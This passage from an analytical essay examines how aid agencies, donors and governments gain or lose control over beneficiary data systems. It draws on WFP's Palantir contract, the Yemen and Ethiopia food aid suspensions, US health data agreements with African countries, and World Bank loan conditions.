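French intelligence offers a comparison from outside the aid sector. Billionaires.Africa's *Alex Karp’s Palantir renews multi-year deal with French intelligence* (2025) reported that the domestic security agency, the DGSI, had renewed its deal with Palantir for three years after working with the company for nearly a decade. Six months later, the prime minister announced a move to a French rival, ChapsVision, according to Glenton's *French intelligence agency drops far-right AI war firm Palantir* (2026). In August, The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* still described the change as under way.

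| Customer and supplier | Who could end the arrangement | Main cost of leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFP and Palantir | WFP | Rebuilding DOTS and retraining staff, at an unknown price | Reported five-year renewal in 2026 |
| UN agencies and IrisGuard | UNHCR and WFP | New cameras and perhaps new iris scans | WFP replaced the bank but kept the cameras |
| South Africa and Cash Paymaster Services | The government, under pressure from the court | Risk of missed payments for about 10 million people | Replaced in 2018 |
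| France's DGSI and Palantir | The French government | Moving nearly ten years of work to new software | Replacement announced in 2026 |

France's decision suggests that a customer can choose to leave Palantir even after a long relationship and a recent renewal. But France has a large budget and a domestic software industry to support, and choosing a new supplier is easier than completing the move. WFP would have to pay for two systems during the changeover while its funding is falling.

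Recipients did not decide whether the supplier stayed in any of the three aid cases. WFP warned in an evaluation that its digital programmes risked failing people by not including them meaningfully in choices about technology. South Africans could at least vote and go to court, and Black Sash won limits on the use of their data in a 2017 case. Syrians in Zaatari could not vote in Jordan and had little prospect of suing WFP because of the UN's immunity.

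### The case for outside suppliers

Even so, replacing a company with a public body can leave recipients worse off. South Africa's Post Office took over most of the grant payments in 2018 and issued millions of new cards within months. SASSA also closed most of the places where people had collected cash, so some rural recipients had to travel further. Then employees of Postbank, the Post Office's banking division, printed out the master key that protected the cards. Thieves stole about 56 million rand, and replacing 12 million cards was estimated to cost Postbank 1 billion rand.

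Agencies also hire outsiders because they lack the staff to do the work, which is why Kenya's health authority relied on Safaricom. WFP's main skill is moving food, and its own attempts at software had left it with systems that could not share data. To replace DOTS, it would need engineers whom technology companies can pay far more than WFP can.

A company can also spread its costs across customers. If a platform costs $20 million to develop and 40 customers use it, each needs to contribute only $500,000. An agency that built the same platform alone would pay the full $20 million and would still need staff to repair it at night.

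These are good reasons to use a supplier but not to accept whatever contract it offers. Before signing, while companies are still competing for the work, a ministry can insist on keeping the original fingerprint scans, receiving its data in an open format and getting six months' help when it changes supplier. It can also rehearse the change once a year by restoring a copy of the registry on another system and paying one district from it. If these terms cut the cost of replacing Safi's contractor from $3 million to $500,000, the most the contractor could overcharge on a five-year contract without losing the work would fall from $600,000 a year to $100,000.

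## Whether donors gain power over governments

A ministry that negotiates good exit terms with its contractor may still have to accept its funder's terms. Donors and lenders can use funding to gain control over data in three main ways: by attaching conditions to a grant or loan, by demanding proof of where the money went, or by stopping payment.

Suppose the foreign government that funds Safi's grants insists on fingerprint registration. The ministry can refuse, but then it has to find the money elsewhere. Even without requiring fingerprints, the donor can have the same effect by demanding proof that each grant reached the right person, because the ministry must then keep records that name people and let somebody check them. Suspending the grants puts the most pressure on the ministry, but Safi would lose her income before any official was affected.

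### Yemen's dispute over biometric registration

In 2019 WFP was feeding more than 10 million people a month in Yemen. Many of them lived in the north, where the Houthi movement had taken the capital, Sanaa, in 2014. *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019) reports that in December 2018 WFP found that food was being systematically diverted through a local partner connected to the Houthi authorities. WFP then pressed the Houthis harder to accept biometric registration, which it was already using in areas held by Yemen's internationally recognised government.

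Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, said that both sides in Yemen's war had used aid for their own benefit, and that the Houthis had given food to their fighters or sold it (quoted in Welsh, 2019, *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*).

The Houthis signed an outline of the biometric plan in January 2019 and objected to it in April, according to slides that WFP (2019) showed its board. People familiar with the talks told El Yaakoubi and Barrington that Houthi leaders had realised the system would bypass their supervision. They wanted the Social Welfare Fund, an agency based in Sanaa, to run it instead. Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior leader, said that WFP's insistence on controlling the data broke Yemeni law. He said WFP had also rejected alternatives, such as giving people cash, and pointed out that WFP took money from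 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which led the military coalition against the Houthis.

Both objections had some force. An agency under Houthi control could hardly check whether Houthi officials were stealing food. But any authority at war would worry if an organisation partly funded by its enemies held a fingerprint database of its population.

In June 2019 WFP stopped general food distributions in Sanaa city, affecting 850,000 people, but kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Yemenis welcome return of food aid in Sanaa* describes how Juma'a Saleh, a mother of eight, borrowed from neighbours to buy food and went without medicine for her daughter's kidney condition.

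The two sides reached an agreement in August, and food distributions resumed after about two months. WFP announced in *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019) that it would register 9 million people in Houthi areas. But Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen* reports that the biometric system was still not running there eight months after the suspension.

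Whether such a suspension is worthwhile depends partly on how much food was reaching the right people beforehand. If thieves were taking half, a two-month suspension would deprive families of as much food as two months of theft, so a system that ended all theft would make up the loss two months after food returned. If thieves were taking a tenth, making up the loss would take 18 months. Later food also can't undo the harm to a child who went hungry in the meantime. In northern Yemen, biometric registration never got beyond pilots, so families lost food during the suspension without getting most of the promised benefit.

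In December 2023 WFP stopped general food distributions throughout northern Yemen. It made the decision in consultation with donors, saying it was short of money and had failed to agree with the Houthis on cutting the number of recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. An independent evaluation for WFP (2025) found that the pause had worsened severe hunger, and that WFP had not fully analysed the risks of removing people from its lists. The evaluators also described growing donor pressure for accountability and continuing disagreement with the authorities over who would control the data.

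The Houthis eventually agreed to let WFP register families by name, without biometrics, in three districts, and emergency food aid resumed in some areas in August 2024. According to a WFP audit (2025), WFP staff had drafted an agreement to extend the registration to all 221 districts under Houthi control. The work stopped after the Houthis detained UN staff, one WFP employee died in detention, and the United States ordered a halt to its funding. In November 2025 WFP assisted nobody in the north, and by January 2026 it was closing its operation there, according to *Yemen* (Hallam, 2026).

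WFP and its donors could stop food aid but could not make the Houthis accept a fingerprint database. The recognised government in the south had not approved WFP's biometric plans for 2023 to 2025 either, although WFP collected biometrics there where it could.

### Ethiopia after the 2023 suspension

Ethiopia's government gave up much more. In 2023 USAID investigators found 2,000 tonnes of the agency's wheat on sale, enough to feed 134,000 people for a month. USAID staff also visited 63 flour mills in seven of the country's nine regions and saw significant diversion of aid, according to CTV News' *US says it has suspended all food aid to Ethiopia*. USAID and WFP stopped food aid to the war-damaged Tigray region that spring and to the whole country in June.

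About 20 million Ethiopians relied on the suspended food aid. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. resumes food aid deliveries to Ethiopia after halt over 'widespread' theft* (2023) cites reports linking thousands of deaths in Tigray to the suspension. Researchers had verified 1,329 deaths from hunger there, but their count began with the November 2022 truce, before the suspension, so it does not show how many people the suspension killed.

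USAID was partly responsible for missing the theft. Its Office of Inspector General found in *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) that gaps in the agency's own monitoring and incident reporting had made widespread diversion harder to detect.

In October 2023 USAID resumed food aid for about a million refugees after the government agreed to stop storing, transporting and distributing it. The next month USAID announced that it would resume food aid to the rest of the country in December for a one-year trial. *Statement by Spokesperson Jessica Jennings* says the government had agreed to give American monitors unimpeded access and to make changes that would help aid organisations select recipients by need.

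The changes affected some decisions more than others. The table, based on an audit by WFP (2025), covers WFP's emergency food programme for Ethiopians.

| Decision | Before the suspension | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which districts get food | Federal government | Federal government |
| Which households qualify | Regional and local officials | Residents and charities, under WFP's lead |
| Who keeps the list | Regional governments, on paper | WFP, in a digital registry |
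| Who hands out the food | Government bodies and charities | Charities under contract to WFP |

WFP gained the most from the new rules. Officials had previously given it only total numbers, and it often did not know who got the food. Residents and their delegates now choose vulnerable households using written criteria, and charities draw up the lists. WFP checks the lists with home visits and repeats the selection if more than 15 percent of households are wrongly included or left out.

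Donors got better information and a smaller role for local officials without having to run a registry themselves. But WFP's Ethiopia office put the extra cost of the changes at $88.9 million, 71 percent of it for the recurring expense of working through charities instead of regional governments.

The results for recipients were mixed. Community leaders used to collect food for many households and share it out by their own criteria, which is harder when each family is listed in its own name. But being on the list did not guarantee food. The first round of selection registered about 10.2 million people, while in December 2024 WFP assisted 680,734, as it was matching its programme to its funds and serving districts in rotation.

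Recipients also had little say over what they received. WFP's investigators examined three regions and found no evidence of a large-scale scheme by its employees or partners to steal food before distribution. They found that many recipients sold part of their rations, often to pay for soap, clean water, grain milling or transport. The auditors noted that giving cash could reduce these sales, but that donors had little interest in providing it.

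These are WFP's findings about its own operation, and they don't clear local officials or soldiers. But some of the grain in the flour mills may have been sold by families who were entitled to it and needed money more. A fingerprint check can't stop such sales, because they happen after the right person has collected the food.

WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout*, an audit published in December 2025, examined the software the agency built to meet the new demands. Engineers released three versions between October and December 2023, with little input from the headquarters staff responsible for food distribution. The software calculated rations from the registered size of each household, but the original design did not properly allow for programmes that cap rations for large families. This created a risk of giving people too much or too little.

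The software's reports also did not break down how much food each household had received. If a family was due 60 kilos of grain and got 45, the record could show that somebody had scanned the family's card but not that 15 kilos were missing. To check individual households, a country office had to pay extra for a separate service. (The auditors also state that DOTS, the system WFP runs on Palantir's software, is designed to take only data that do not identify people, which supports WFP's public assurance about recipients' data.)

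By May 2025 WFP had recorded the biometrics of 671,000 people in Ethiopia but was not yet checking them when people collected food, because it was still buying the devices. Donor pressure had therefore produced a large registry but not yet the proof of delivery that donors wanted.

### American health money and African data

In September 2025 the United States announced that it would move much of its health aid into multi-year agreements with governments. The governments would gradually take over the cost of medicines, health workers and data systems. In return, American officials wanted access to data that would let them check results and watch for epidemics.

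A draft agreement that became public that autumn also asked governments to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens soon after finding them. This commitment was to last 25 years, but the funding only five. Companies use such samples to develop tests, drugs and vaccines. In talks on a global pandemic agreement, African governments had been arguing that countries which provide samples should get a fair share of the resulting products. If they promise the samples to the United States separately, they have less to bargain with in those talks.

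Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. More than a dozen African countries had signed by the end of the month, including Rwanda, Uganda, Mozambique and Nigeria. The terms differ by country, so the draft does not reliably show what each government accepted.

A week after Kenya signed, its High Court suspended the parts of the agreement that allowed the transfer of medical and epidemiological data. The Consumers Federation of Kenya had argued that the agreement threatened patients' privacy and that the public had no say in it. The government replied that it would share only combined data that did not identify anyone. The interim order did not decide whether the agreement was lawful, but it showed that a court could block data sharing after the government had accepted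 it.

Zimbabwe's government broke off talks with the United States on an agreement worth $367 million over five years. In February 2026 a spokesman said the United States wanted samples and data without guaranteeing Zimbabweans access to any resulting medicines. American officials said they would wind down health aid to the country. Zambia's government asked for changes to a proposed agreement worth about $1 billion.

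A donor has good reason to ask for some of these data. If it pays for HIV drugs for 400 patients at a clinic, it needs to know roughly how many collected them, and monthly totals would usually be enough. Totals can still expose people when the numbers are small. If a village clinic reports one HIV-positive girl aged 14, her neighbours may be able to guess who she is. An agreement could prevent this by requiring that small groups be combined before any data leave the country.

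These cases suggest that donors can shape the terms on which governments share data, but not that governments have no choice. Zimbabwe could refuse because its leaders were prepared to lose the money. Patients, who took no part in the talks, were the most exposed to the consequences.

### World Bank loans and their conditions

Lenders can influence data systems more gradually. A development bank often pays out a loan in stages, each tied to a result. For example, it might release $10 million when an outside checker confirms that a ministry has registered 2 million households. The ministry then has a strong reason to register people quickly. Unless another payment depends on answering appeals, it has much less reason to hire staff who can correct mistakes.

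The choice of conditions therefore matters more than whether a loan has any. In 2020 the World Bank approved its part of a $430 million package for digital identity in Nigeria. The other lenders were France's development agency and the European Investment Bank. The lenders used their influence to demand legal rights for Nigerians, making part of the money conditional on a data protection law, which Nigeria adopted in 2023.

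But the lenders had less influence over what the government did with its identity system. In December 2020 Nigeria's government ordered people to link their phone numbers to their national identity numbers, saying this would help it trace kidnappers and other criminals. In April 2022 it blocked outgoing calls from more than 70 million lines whose owners had not complied. This gave officials considerable power over citizens, including people who had never applied for aid.

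The World Bank has the most influence where a government has no other way to pay for a registry. Nearly all registries in sub-Saharan Africa have had outside finance or technical help. Even where governments depend on the Bank for money, ministers may want the system for their own reasons. Kenya's government reportedly ignored the Bank's warning about its health premiums. In Jordan, the Bank and the government both supported Takaful's formula.

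### Governments that gain from the same systems

Many governments want these systems and argue mainly about who will hold the data, which suggests that donors do not simply take power from them. The dispute with the Houthis was over who would manage a list of hungry families, not whether to have one. They wanted an agency in Sanaa to manage it, which would have given them more control over who ate in the areas they ruled.

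Bangladesh's government likewise sought access to records that UNHCR helped create, and now uses them to police elections and passports. Kenya's government took over refugee registration from UNHCR. In both countries, outside money and expertise helped build records that strengthened the state's control over refugees.

A donor and a government can both gain power at the expense of the people who receive aid. If a donor requires a ministry to fingerprint every applicant, the donor gets better evidence for its auditors, and the ministry gets a database that the police may later ask to search.

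Ethiopia fits this pattern less well, because local officials lost control over who received food. But the federal government still chose the districts and remained the main source of evidence on how many people were hungry. Officials told WFP's auditors that the new selection process might be leaving out people in need. They had an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable when a programme has food for only a fraction of the people it has registered.

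### When donors leave

A donor that can close a data system by withdrawing its money has great power over it, but little influence over what happens after the donor leaves. In early 2025 the United States ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had measured health and living conditions in about 90 countries since the 1980s. Many governments relied on them for basic facts such as child mortality. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some of the surveys under way, so a private American donor partly replaced a public one.

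The American government's famine warning service, FEWS NET, also went offline for several months that year. Other agencies kept publishing food security data, but governments and aid organisations lost an independent check on whether a famine was coming.

A national registry may decline more slowly. Suppose a donor has been paying to survey 2 million households every four years, at the average cost of $9.56 each. The ministry would need about $4.8 million a year to take over the surveys, plus the cost of staff and servers. If it kept the servers running but stopped the surveys, benefits would still go out on time. However, the registry would become a little less accurate each year, and nobody would know which families it was missing.

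WFP is already having trouble maintaining what donors asked it to build. In April 2025 it expected 40 percent less funding for the year than in 2024. Its Ethiopia office, which had just taken over selection and registration from local officials, planned to cut at least 37 percent of its positions. Auditors reviewing the new food-tracking software found that WFP had given its headquarters teams no extra money to introduce it in other countries, even though those teams were losing staff.

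Cuts also weaken the audits that donors rely on. At 18 of 85 country offices, the last internal audit was more than ten years old, according to WFP, and the auditors dropped five planned assignments in 2025. Donors that cut funding may therefore find it harder to learn what happens to the money they still give.

When a donor withdraws, a government could regain control if its own staff can run the system. They would need the data, the passwords, the technical instructions and a budget, and the donor can arrange most of this before it leaves. But the donor may have good reason to withhold the data. The Houthis had detained WFP staff, for example, so WFP could hardly give them its records on people in northern Yemen.

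Those records remain after the operation closes its offices and ends its staff contracts. In 2024 WFP's registry held biographic details of about 2.7 million people who received food without biometric checks, most of them apparently in the north. WFP still has to decide whether to keep the data in case food aid resumes or erase it before anyone else can get hold of it.
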